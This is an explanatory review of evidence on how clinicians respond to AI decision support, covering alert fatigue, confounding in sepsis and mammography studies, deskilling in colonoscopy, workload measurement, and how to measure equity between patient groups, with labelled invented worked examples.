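Even rejected advice can affect care. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of systems that analyse data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Clinicians who disagreed with a system often kept to their own judgement but looked at the case again. Some ordered a test, called a colleague, re-examined the patient or monitored them more closely. A senior doctor in Singapore described searching further back in a patient's history whenever a diabetes tool's advice differed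 from the treatment plan.

An experiment that records only whether the clinician switched to the AI's answer would miss cases where a rejected warning still prompts further tests. Suppose a doctor rejects a correct warning about kidney failure but orders a blood test to be sure, and the test reveals the problem. The rejection would look like under-reliance, although the warning helped the patient. If the warning is wrong, the same caution leads to an unnecessary test.

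Parsons and colleagues argue that AI advice can be useful even when clinicians disregard it. The evidence shows that this happens, but not how often. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, in which people may remember their careful responses better than their careless ones. Only eight of the studies involved systems already in clinical use, and the others tested prototypes or mock-ups.

Clinicians also described ignoring advice altogether. One emergency physician said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it" because it did not help with the next decision. Clinicians generally preferred specific suggestions, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, to a bare percentage. In one project, developers replaced percentages with three risk levels soon after introducing the system, and clinicians found the levels easier to act on.

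The earlier a warning comes, the less a doctor can see at the bedside to confirm it. A nurse who relayed sepsis warnings explained that doctors were reluctant to treat patients whose vital signs were still stable, although the warnings were meant to prompt treatment before patients got worse. Waiting for confirmation makes a false alarm less likely to cause harm, but it uses up the time the warning was supposed to gain.

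### Alert fatigue

A tool that runs in the background doesn't rely on clinicians to ask for advice, but it can interrupt them too often. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving many of them, especially when most are false or unimportant. An anaesthetist in the review by Parsons and colleagues said that a low alert threshold tires people out, while a high one leaves too little chance to prevent the complication.

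The invented example below shows why the more sensitive setting is not always better. It assumes that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and that staff respond to a smaller share of alerts when there are more of them.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged (of 20) | 16 | 12 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged (of 980) | 98 | 29 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 29% |
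| Share of alerts that staff answer | 60% | 90% |
| Patients with sepsis whose alert staff answer | about 10 | about 11 |

The high threshold misses four more patients with sepsis, but staff respond to slightly more of the true cases and receive about a third as many alerts. This result depends on the assumed response rates, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

A low response rate does not prove alert fatigue, because staff may be sensibly ignoring false alarms or already treating the patient. Better evidence would be a fall in the response rate to correct alerts as the total number of alerts increases. But this could also happen on a busy ward, where more patients trigger alerts and staff have less time to answer them.

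### Fast responses to a sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool that monitors hospital patients for sepsis, illustrates how hard it is to link clinicians' responses to patients' outcomes. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others. After adjustment for the patients' condition, the difference was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

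Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it measures the difference between fast and slow responses, not between having TREWS and not having it. Fast responses may save lives, since delayed treatment of sepsis is dangerous. But they may also be more common on calm wards, where patients receive better care in other ways. In this invented example, the speed of the response makes no difference on either ward:

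| | Deaths after a fast response | Deaths after a slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Calm ward | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Busy ward | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Both wards | 140 of 1,100 (12.7%) | 160 of 900 (17.8%) |

Fast responses appear to reduce deaths by five percentage points only because most fast responses happen on the calm ward. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the ward, affects both the speed of the response and the outcome.

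Differences between cases can also bias comparisons of fast and slow responses. Doctors may respond quickly to a young patient with obvious signs of infection and slowly to a frail patient with several illnesses that could explain the same signs. The younger patient was more likely to survive anyway, so fast responses would look more beneficial than they are. If the most obvious cases are also the most severe, fast responses would instead look less beneficial than they are.

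Statistical adjustment can account for differences captured in hospital records, such as age and blood pressure. It works less well for factors such as the number of nurses on duty or how ill a patient looked. A trial that randomised wards to receive the alerts or have them silenced would avoid most of this confounding and show whether TREWS improves on ordinary care.

### PRAIM and the choice of viewer

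PRAIM was a much larger, non-randomised study of routine breast screening in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 463,094 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. The radiologists could read each mammogram in a viewer with AI software from Vara or in their ordinary viewer. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists reading her mammogram used the AI viewer.

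The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and similar shares of women were called back for further tests. The study was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the radiologists' choice of viewer could still have biased the comparison.

Suppose skilled radiologists find 7 cancers per 1,000 women and others find 5, whichever viewer they use. If skilled radiologists read 75% of the mammograms in the AI group and 25% in the other group, the detection rates would be 6.5 and 5.5. That is the same gap of one cancer per 1,000, with no contribution from AI.

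Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read the mammogram, which makes this explanation less likely. They also adjusted for the AI's assessment of the image. Radiologists could still have chosen the AI viewer for reasons that neither adjustment captures. AI would look better than it is if they opened the viewer more often for women with a suspicious history, and worse if they saved it for quick, apparently normal cases.

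PRAIM did not randomise women, but its result is more credible because MASAI, which did, also found more cancers with AI. PRAIM adds evidence that a gain is possible when many radiologists use the software as they see fit, but it could not yet report interval cancers.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Observation over time can also show whether a tool changes how clinicians work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can mark possible growths on the live video. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which such software raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

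Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of this size, although examinations by the same endoscopist are not fully independent.

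One explanation is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An endoscopist who gets used to software highlighting growths may search the bowel wall less thoroughly, and then miss more of them when it is off. The endoscopists were experienced, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention or search habits seems more plausible, and might be easier to reverse.

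The difference between the periods could have other causes. After the centres introduced AI, they allocated examinations to AI or no AI by date, which limits the risk that doctors reserved the software for certain patients. But patients were not randomised to the earlier or later period. If the later patients were younger or had fewer symptoms, doctors would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The centres also became busier, performing 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Endoscopists with more patients may have spent less time on each one, and shorter inspections tend to find fewer adenomas. They may also have made less effort on days without AI because they regarded those examinations as inferior, even if their skill had not changed.

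The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that endoscopists had achieved without AI in the earlier period. If the software helped at these centres as it did in the randomised trials, something else must have lowered detection in the later period. A change in the patients or the workload would affect examinations both with and without AI. Deskilling could also affect both, if endoscopists had become less attentive and the software made up for only part of the loss.

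Later evidence has not settled the question. In Sánchez's 2026 review, the case for lost skill still rests on this single study, which he classes as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, warns in ynet's *בני אדם טועים יותר*, an article sponsored by his hospital, that constant help with decisions may erode the ability to make them. He likens this to relying on a navigation app and proposes leaving some of the reasoning for the doctor to complete. His opinion is informed, but he presents no measurements of doctors' skills. Obong’o and colleagues did not examine whether Penda's clinicians had become dependent on AI Consult, and note that there is little research on what happens when such a tool is withdrawn.

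A stronger test would randomise endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients without it. If only the AI group got worse, the decline could not be explained by changes in patients or workload that affected both groups. If researchers kept measuring detection after removing the software, they could see whether the endoscopists recovered.

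## Measuring mental workload

Cognitive load may help explain why doctors opened SHAKED less often later in their shifts, but testing this would require measuring that load. High load can make decisions worse. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links overload to task errors, less flexible decisions and reliance on default thinking.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

NASA-TLX is the standard workload questionnaire, in which people rate six aspects of a task after doing it. The descriptions below condense the wording in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians. The ratings are invented and run from 0 to 100.

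| Scale | What it asks | Without AI | With AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering the task required | 60 | 75 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much clicking, scrolling and other activity it required | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Performance | How successful the person felt (a high rating means poor) | 30 | 30 | 3 |
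| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform that well | 60 | 65 | 4 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | 40 | 30 | 2 |

There are two common ways to calculate a total:

Raw score = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

To set the weights, the person looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it.

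In the example, the raw score falls from 45 to 40 with AI, while the weighted score rises from 51 to 54. The raw score falls because the AI relieved time pressure. The weighted score rises because mental demand and effort both increased, and this doctor gives them more weight. Researchers who report only the raw score could conclude that the AI reduced the workload even though the task became more mentally demanding.

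NASA-TLX ratings depend on how well people remember a task and how well they noticed their own effort. People also know whether they had AI help, so their opinion of the AI can affect their ratings.

### Reaction times and eye movements

A secondary task can detect effort that people do not notice. In one version, a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button in response. Responses slow down as the main task takes more attention.

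White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used this method with 20 computer science students who read short programs with or without Gemini, Google's chatbot. Excluding periods when the students were typing, reactions were 11.2% slower with Gemini, but the students' workload ratings did not change. Reactions were also 6.9% slower in a quiz afterwards, when nobody could use the chatbot. Students who had relied on its explanations may then have had to work out more of the code themselves.

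The participants were students reading code, so the size of the effect may differ for doctors. The experiment does show that people can work harder with AI without reporting it. The method is hard to use in a real clinic because pressing a button every few seconds would disturb the consultation.

Eye tracking interferes less with the work. A device in front of the screen shines infrared light on the eyes and uses the reflections to calculate where the person is looking (RSNA). In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas of mammograms and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer (Iversen, 2025, *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*), and the AI was Transpara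 2.1.0 (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*).

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found a different pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with simulated AI boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered more of the lungs. They always read the images with boxes first, so unfamiliarity with the set-up may explain some of the extra time.

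Eye tracking shows where radiologists look but not how hard they are thinking. If they spend less time on areas of the breast that the AI left unmarked, the AI may have saved them unnecessary searching, or they may be neglecting those areas.

### Why less time can mean harder work

Time on task is easy to record but is a poor measure of effort. A radiologist who reads 90 easy images at half a minute each and 10 hard ones at three minutes each takes 75 minutes. If AI takes over the easy images, the session lasts 30 minutes, but the radiologist no longer has easy images as a rest between the hard ones. Something similar may have happened to a lesser degree in MASAI, where high-risk images made up a larger share of the remaining readings.

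Researchers can also estimate load from the clicks that a patient record system logs. *Evaluating Cognitive Load in Clinical Workflows Highlights Leverage Points* used this method for visits at which a doctor might start a patient on a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Prescribing was more appropriate when doctors performed a moderate number of repetitive actions than when they performed very few or very many. A low count may therefore reflect either efficiency or inattention.

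### What the 2026 review could pool

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review and meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers studies that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The reviewers searched for work from January 2015 to January 2026 and found 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals. Fifteen of the studies were from the United States.

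Thirteen studies tested ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Only six tested tools that help with clinical decisions, three of them for medical images. Of the remaining two, one tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, and the other tested an app meant to relieve burnout in nurses.

The reviewers pooled results only for documentation:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
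|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD (−3.64 to 1.07) | Very low |
| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 SD (−2.81 to −0.11) | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD (−2.16 to −0.42) | Moderate |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | −0.24 SD (−1.10 to 0.61) | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points (−0.58 to −0.12) | Low |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | Low |

Standard deviation (SD) measures how much scores vary between people. If clinicians' ratings have an SD of 20 points, an effect of −1.29 SD is a fall of about 26 points.

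The confidence intervals are wide because the reviewers used a cautious method that allows for the small number of studies. With two studies, this method gives an interval about 6.5 times as wide as the conventional one. The conventional interval for mental demand would have been −1.65 to −0.93, which looks conclusive but relies heavily on two studies that disagreed about the size of the effect.

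The reviewers also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting. For burnout, the interval runs from an odds ratio of 0.06 to 3.82. A hospital that introduces a scribe could therefore see a large drop in burnout, no change or an increase.

The certainty ratings use GRADE, a standard system with four levels from very low to high. The review's abstract reports moderate certainty that scribes reduce cognitive workload, but only effort has that rating in the table. Even that rating seems generous, because both studies behind the first three rows compared clinicians' ratings before and after they started using a scribe, with no control group. One of the three studies behind the work exhaustion result tested the tool for drafting replies, so that result is not only about scribes.

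The reviewers did not pool the studies of imaging AI and decision support because the tools and methods differed too much. They rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

### Randomised trials of AI scribes

The reviewers describe two randomised trials of scribes, both from 2025. In one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual note-writing. Task load, measured with four questions derived from NASA-TLX, fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla compared with usual care. How large these reductions are depends on whether the four 100-point ratings were averaged or added to give a score out of 400. Work exhaustion fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4.

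Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX Copilot had no clear effect on it. Yet task load fell at least as much with DAX Copilot as with Nabla, so physicians can feel less burdened without saving time.

In the other trial, Afshar and colleagues followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. All started without the scribe, Abridge, and began using it at randomly assigned times. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62).

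In a smaller experiment, *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, 40 clinicians used Abridge in one clinic session and wrote notes as usual in another, in random order. According to the reviewers, the clinicians' total on three NASA-TLX scales was 47% lower with Abridge (118.2 versus 221.2).

Participants in all three studies knew when they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. In surveys without randomisation, the clinicians who reply may also be the ones who like the tool. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that the average score fell from 72.1 to 31.9 after emergency departments introduced a scribe. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and the two groups were mostly different people.

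Even if scribes reduce load, decision advice may not. A scribe takes over writing notes that doctors would otherwise have to write themselves, and doctors can check the draft against their own memory of the conversation. But a doctor may not know whether a suggested diagnosis is right, and checking it can mean going back to the patient, the images or the literature. The doctor also still has to make the original decision.

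It is also unclear from the scribe trials how much checking a draft needs. Neither of the two larger trials measured note accuracy or patient safety, so some of the relief could have come from clinicians signing drafts without reading them closely.

### Workload during diagnosis and treatment decisions

Few studies have measured workload while clinicians used AI to make decisions. The table lists four from the review and one on mental health assessments, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*. Scores are NASA-TLX totals unless otherwise noted.

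| Tool | Participants or cases | Comparison | Workload without the tool | Workload with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI detection (2024) | 91 cases | Before its introduction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sepsis prediction in children (2025) | 40 clinicians and nurses | Before its introduction | 43 | 57 |
| Support for massive blood transfusion (2023) | 44 doctors and nurses | Paper guidance | 64.5 | 57.1 |
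| PedsGuide, an app for treating children (2019) | 32 physicians | Simulated cases without it | 11.8 (mental demand) | 6.3 (mental demand) |
| Mental health assessment reports | Mental health clinicians | Usual referral information | 3.9 (scale of 0 to 6) | 3.5 (scale of 0 to 6) |

The clearest unfavourable result was for the sepsis tool, with which workload rose by 14 points. The reviewers cite 10 points as the smallest difference that matters in practice. They attribute the increase to alerts that staff had to check, although a comparison over time may also reflect other changes in the department. The transfusion tool lowered workload by 7.4 points, which is statistically reliable but below the 10-point threshold. It was compared with a paper document, so the study shows an advantage of using a computer tool over paper, not necessarily of using AI.

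The reviewers call the prostate study a critical negative finding because reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, an increase they mention in connection with complex cases. But the radiologists' workload ratings did not clearly change, and longer reading time does not prove greater strain. The result for PedsGuide is uncertain because the review's table shows that mental demand nearly halved, while the reviewers state in the discussion that the app did not lower mental workload.

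The separate scales are worth reporting because their results can differ. In the mental health study, clinicians found assessments with the AI tool less mentally demanding, less hurried and less unpleasant, but they did not report working any less hard.

Two broader reviews confirm that researchers rarely measure mental workload. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) covered 44 experiments with experts in medicine and other fields and concluded that the systems' effect on psychological load remains unclear. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists 16 studies that measured the accuracy of people's decisions with AI, but only five that measured mental demand or task load.

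### Freed attention and verification burden

AI advice can free attention for difficult cases by saving the clinician a search, or take up attention by adding a second opinion to reconcile with their own. Verification burden is the extra effort of checking AI output before using it. The reviewers connect it with the 1983 work on the "ironies of automation" by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that systems built to reduce human work often create new work because someone has to monitor them. Better design can remove the effort caused by a confusing screen, but some checking remains necessary as long as the AI can be wrong and the clinician is responsible.

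Whether advice saves effort overall depends on how often it helps. Suppose that checking each piece of advice costs 2 units of effort, and that useful advice saves 5 units of searching. The clinician comes out ahead only if the advice is useful in more than 40% of cases (2 ÷ 5). An alert that is usually false will fall short of this, while a system that finds the right passage in a long record may easily exceed it. (The numbers are invented.)

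Explanations could make checking easier, or they could add more to read. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites one study that found no significant difference in cognitive load between AI with and without explanations. Another study it cites, which used chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, found that load varied with the type of explanation.

Some tools may increase workload because clinicians have to check the AI's output, but this "verification burden" is still a hypothesis. None of the 21 studies in the 2026 review measured the burden with a validated instrument, so the reviewers could not tell whether AI reduces clinicians' mental work or moves it from writing to checking.

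### Lighter work and weaker checking

If most of the effort of using AI goes into checking it, clinicians who report a lower load may be checking less. The 2017 prescribing experiment partly supports this. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, reanalysed its data to see how often the students had looked up drugs in a reference. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the paper, students were less likely to look drugs up when they had alerts, even when the alerts were wrong. Less checking was associated with more errors.

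The researchers also measured the students' cognitive load. They expected high load to cause automation bias, but students who made omission errors reported lower load than those who did not. The most likely explanation is that these students put too little effort into the task. However, the researchers did not randomise effort, and students who found the cases easy may have been overconfident for other reasons.

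High workload can also weaken clinicians' checking of the AI's output. Pathologists working against a countdown, for example, gave more weight to the AI's estimate. A clinician may therefore check too little either because the work feels easy or because they have no capacity left, so a workload score alone is not enough to identify the safer level.

The chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues suggests that readers also differ in this respect. One of the three radiologists typically spent about five seconds on an image that the simulated AI had marked with a correct box, while the other two spent 13 to 15 seconds. On 24 images where the AI had either missed a lesion or marked a healthy lung, the faster radiologist was right 15 times without the boxes and only 4 times with them. The other two did equally well in both conditions, with 19 and 17 right answers. But the faster radiologist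 was also quick without AI, so the boxes did not cause the speed. With only three readers, the link between speed and over-reliance could be a coincidence.

Other results show that work can become lighter or faster without more mistakes. Pathologists who used PulmoFoundation spent less time on each case and were more accurate, though nobody measured their mental load. In a simulation of medication alerts, a redesign that put patient data beside the warning and the text in a table slightly reduced the workload prescribers reported and cut their median errors from four to two. The prescribers had less to search for, so the lower workload may not have come from skipping checks.

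## How differences between patient groups are measured

*Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a 2026 review, found that only 13% of 166 articles on the subject defined equity. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the AI itself is equally accurate for each group, whether clinicians who use it are equally accurate for each group, and whether the groups end up equally healthy.

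The answers can differ. Clinicians may catch the AI's mistakes in a group for which it works badly, so that their decisions are equally good for everyone. Equally good decisions can still lead to unequal health. Suppose that clinicians correctly refer 90% of sick patients in both a city and the surrounding countryside, but that 80% of the referred urban patients and 60% of the referred rural ones can get to the hospital. Treatment then reaches 72% of sick urban patients and 54% of sick rural ones. (All figures for urban and rural patients, here and below, are invented.)

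Most research measures only the AI's own accuracy. About two thirds of the work on fairness between groups reviewed in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) compared a model's performance across those groups. Some studies compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI.

### Both groups gain and the gap widens

Suppose that AI advice changes the accuracy of clinicians' decisions as follows:

| | Unaided | Assisted | Gain |
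|---|---|---|---|
| Urban patients | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Rural patients | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Equity gap | 10 points | 14 points | |

The interaction effect is the difference between the two gains, here four points. It equals the change in the gap.

Whether the advice has harmed rural patients is debatable. They get better decisions than before, and withdrawing the tool to close the gap would leave both groups worse off. But in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) count it as a group-level harm when a technology improves the health of some groups more than others. Their view is easiest to defend when the groups compete for something scarce. For example, if places in specialist care are limited and better decisions get more urban patients into them, fewer rural patients may get a place.

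A gap between patient groups can narrow on an absolute scale while widening on a relative one. Suppose AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 79% for rural patients and from 80% to 88% for urban patients. The accuracy gap would shrink from ten percentage points to nine, but the rural error rate would rise from 1.5 times the urban rate (30% against 20%) to 1.75 times (21% against 12%). Researchers who choose between these measures after seeing the data can report either a narrowing or a widening.

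### Equal accuracy with more missed disease

Even when accuracy is the same in both groups, the mistakes may not be. In this example, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

| | Missed disease | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban patients | 10 | 90 | 900 (90%) |
| Rural patients | 30 | 70 | 900 (90%) |

Three times as many sick rural patients go undiagnosed. For cancer, that is much worse than 20 extra false alarms, so a study needs to report sensitivity and specificity for each group.

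*Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of models that use patient records, sorts formal tests for differences between patient groups into three families. Independence means that the AI flags the same share of each group. Separation means that the AI's error rate for sick patients is the same in each group, and so is its error rate for healthy patients. Sufficiency means that a given output implies the same chance of disease in each group. Of the 12 studies in the review that used such measures, nine tested separation, three tested independence and one tested sufficiency.

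An AI system that makes mistakes but does better than guessing can't pass all three tests if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose that 20% of urban patients and 5% of rural patients have the disease, and that the system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both groups. It passes separation, but it flags 26% of urban patients and 14% of rural ones, and a flag is right 69% of the time for urban patients and 32% for rural ones. A clinician who trusts every flag equally will therefore act on wrong advice more often when a flagged patient is rural.

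### Three routes to an unequal result

Applying the net-change formula to each group separately shows what can cause unequal gains. The table assumes that the AI and the clinician make mistakes independently and that clinicians never abandon a right answer when the AI agrees with it. Each rural row changes one thing from the urban row.

| | Unaided accuracy | AI accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Gain | Assisted accuracy |
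|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban patients | 80% | 90% | 60% | 65% | 8.0 points | 88.0% |
| Rural, if the AI errs more | 80% | 80% | 60% | 65% | 4.0 points | 84.0% |
| Rural, if clinicians start from lower accuracy | 70% | 90% | 60% | 65% | 13.8 points | 83.8% |
| Rural, if clinicians adopt right advice less often | 80% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 4.4 points | 84.4% |

The AI may make more mistakes for rural patients because its developers trained it on images from city hospitals. It then helps clinicians correct fewer of their own mistakes and gives them more wrong advice to resist, so the gain from using it halves.

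When clinicians start with lower accuracy, they gain more from the AI because they make more mistakes for it to correct, so the gap shrinks from ten points to about four. AI could make accuracy more equal in this way, but that depends on it being as accurate for rural patients as for urban ones. It may not be, since clinicians and AI often struggle with the same cases. If the AI were right for only 67% of rural patients, clinicians' accuracy for this group would rise only from 70% to 74%, as in the earlier example.

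Clinicians may also treat the same advice differently depending on the patient. They might assume that the software was not built for rural patients and dismiss its correct warnings, or have less time to read them in a crowded rural clinic.

The gains in the second and fourth rows are almost identical but need different remedies. A developer can retrain a model that errs more for rural patients, but retraining won't help if the advice is already right and clinicians reject it. Telling these cases apart requires calculating RAIR and RSR for each group, which takes a lot of data. The RSR of the physicians who used CORA came from only 48 decisions, so two equal groups would have 24 each.

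### Why an interaction effect is hard to detect

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains the statistics. Suppose that a trial has N patients, half of them urban and half rural, and that clinicians have AI advice for half of each group. The average effect of the advice is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 patients. The interaction effect combines four averages, each from only N/4 patients. If σ is the standard deviation of the results within each group, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, are:

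Standard error of the average effect = √(σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)) = 2σ ÷ √N

Standard error of the interaction effect = √(4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)) = 4σ ÷ √N

The interaction effect is therefore twice as uncertain. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs a sample four times the size. A smaller one needs more still:

| Gains in the two groups (points) | Average effect | Interaction effect | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
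|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 6 | 12 | the same |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 times |
| 8 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 times |
| 7.5 and 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 16 times |

If urban patients gain eight points and rural patients gain four, a trial would need about 1,500 independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain, and about 13,000 for the same chance of detecting the difference between the groups. Detecting the difference takes even more decisions when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the patients are rural, the fourfold increase in the second row becomes about elevenfold.

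A trial of ordinary size will usually miss a real difference in effect between patient groups. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, calculated that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. Gelman puts the chance at 10% for an interaction half as large, and adds that estimates that reach statistical significance will on average be more than three times too large. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that groups benefit equally, and a striking difference in a small study is probably exaggerated.

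To test whether the advice helps one group more than another, researchers should estimate the interaction effect, which is the difference between its effects in the two groups. They should also give the confidence interval, which shows how large a difference is compatible with the data. Testing each group separately and concluding that the advice works in only one is unreliable. Suppose that the advice helps two groups of equal size equally and that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. Each group then has only about a 51% chance of a significant result, so about half of all such trials would find a significant benefit in exactly one group. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, this pattern appeared between 7% and 64% of the time, depending on the trial's characteristics.

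### When the standard of truth is biased

All these calculations compare each decision with an answer assumed to be correct, but that answer may be wrong more often for one group. The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

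The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on White patients, so a Black patient with low predicted costs could still be very ill. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that cost looked like a good stand-in by some measures of predictive accuracy, so checking the algorithm's predictions only against actual spending could have missed the problem.

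A biased standard also distorts studies of how clinicians use advice. Suppose an algorithm gives a Black patient a low score, but the doctor recognises that the patient is seriously ill and arranges extra help. If researchers define need by spending, they will record the score as correct and the doctor's decision as a mistake, and they would credit a doctor who deferred to the score with good judgement.

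The 2019 result describes one algorithm, and Alderman and colleagues note that once the bias was known, reformulating the algorithm could reduce it. Other measures used to decide who is sick have similar weaknesses. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high in people with darker skin, so a study that defines severe illness by those readings will miss some severely ill patients. Uneven testing has a similar effect. If an AI system correctly flags 80 sick rural patients but only 60% of such patients get the test that confirms the disease, about 32 of those correct flags will look like false alarms.

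### What researchers should report and what they do report

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Researchers should describe known health inequalities between groups, state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for each group, and explain anything they did to make the model fair. They should also report the model's performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals. Alderman and colleagues go further on the data, recommending that researchers name the groups at risk before testing begins, report which groups the data under-represent, and flag labels based on stand-ins such as cost.

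There is less guidance for trials. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items about AI to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces those items, and none requires results by patient group. The closest item concerns analysis of the AI's errors, which 27 of the 74 trial reports reviewed in the paper covered fully. Only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI. TRIPOD+AI concerns the model's own performance, so researchers could follow it and every item that CONSORT-AI adds without reporting whether assisted decisions improved equally across patient groups.

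Many researchers don't report even the AI's own accuracy by patient group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) examined 545 studies published from 2010 to late 2024 that tested commercial radiology software. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the software's performance by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, and eight of these did so for race and ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor company-funded ones were clearly more likely to report results by group.

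Without such results, the overall figure leaves a wide range of possibilities. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

Lunit Insight CXR, a widely tested chest X-ray product, had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. Its sensitivity could therefore be as low as 66% for women, and zero for a group that makes up 14% of patients. The average alone cannot rule out these values, but they are extreme cases and don't indicate how the software is likely to perform. They require the software to detect every case outside the group, and the calculation assumes that the group's share is the same among patients with the disease as among all patients.

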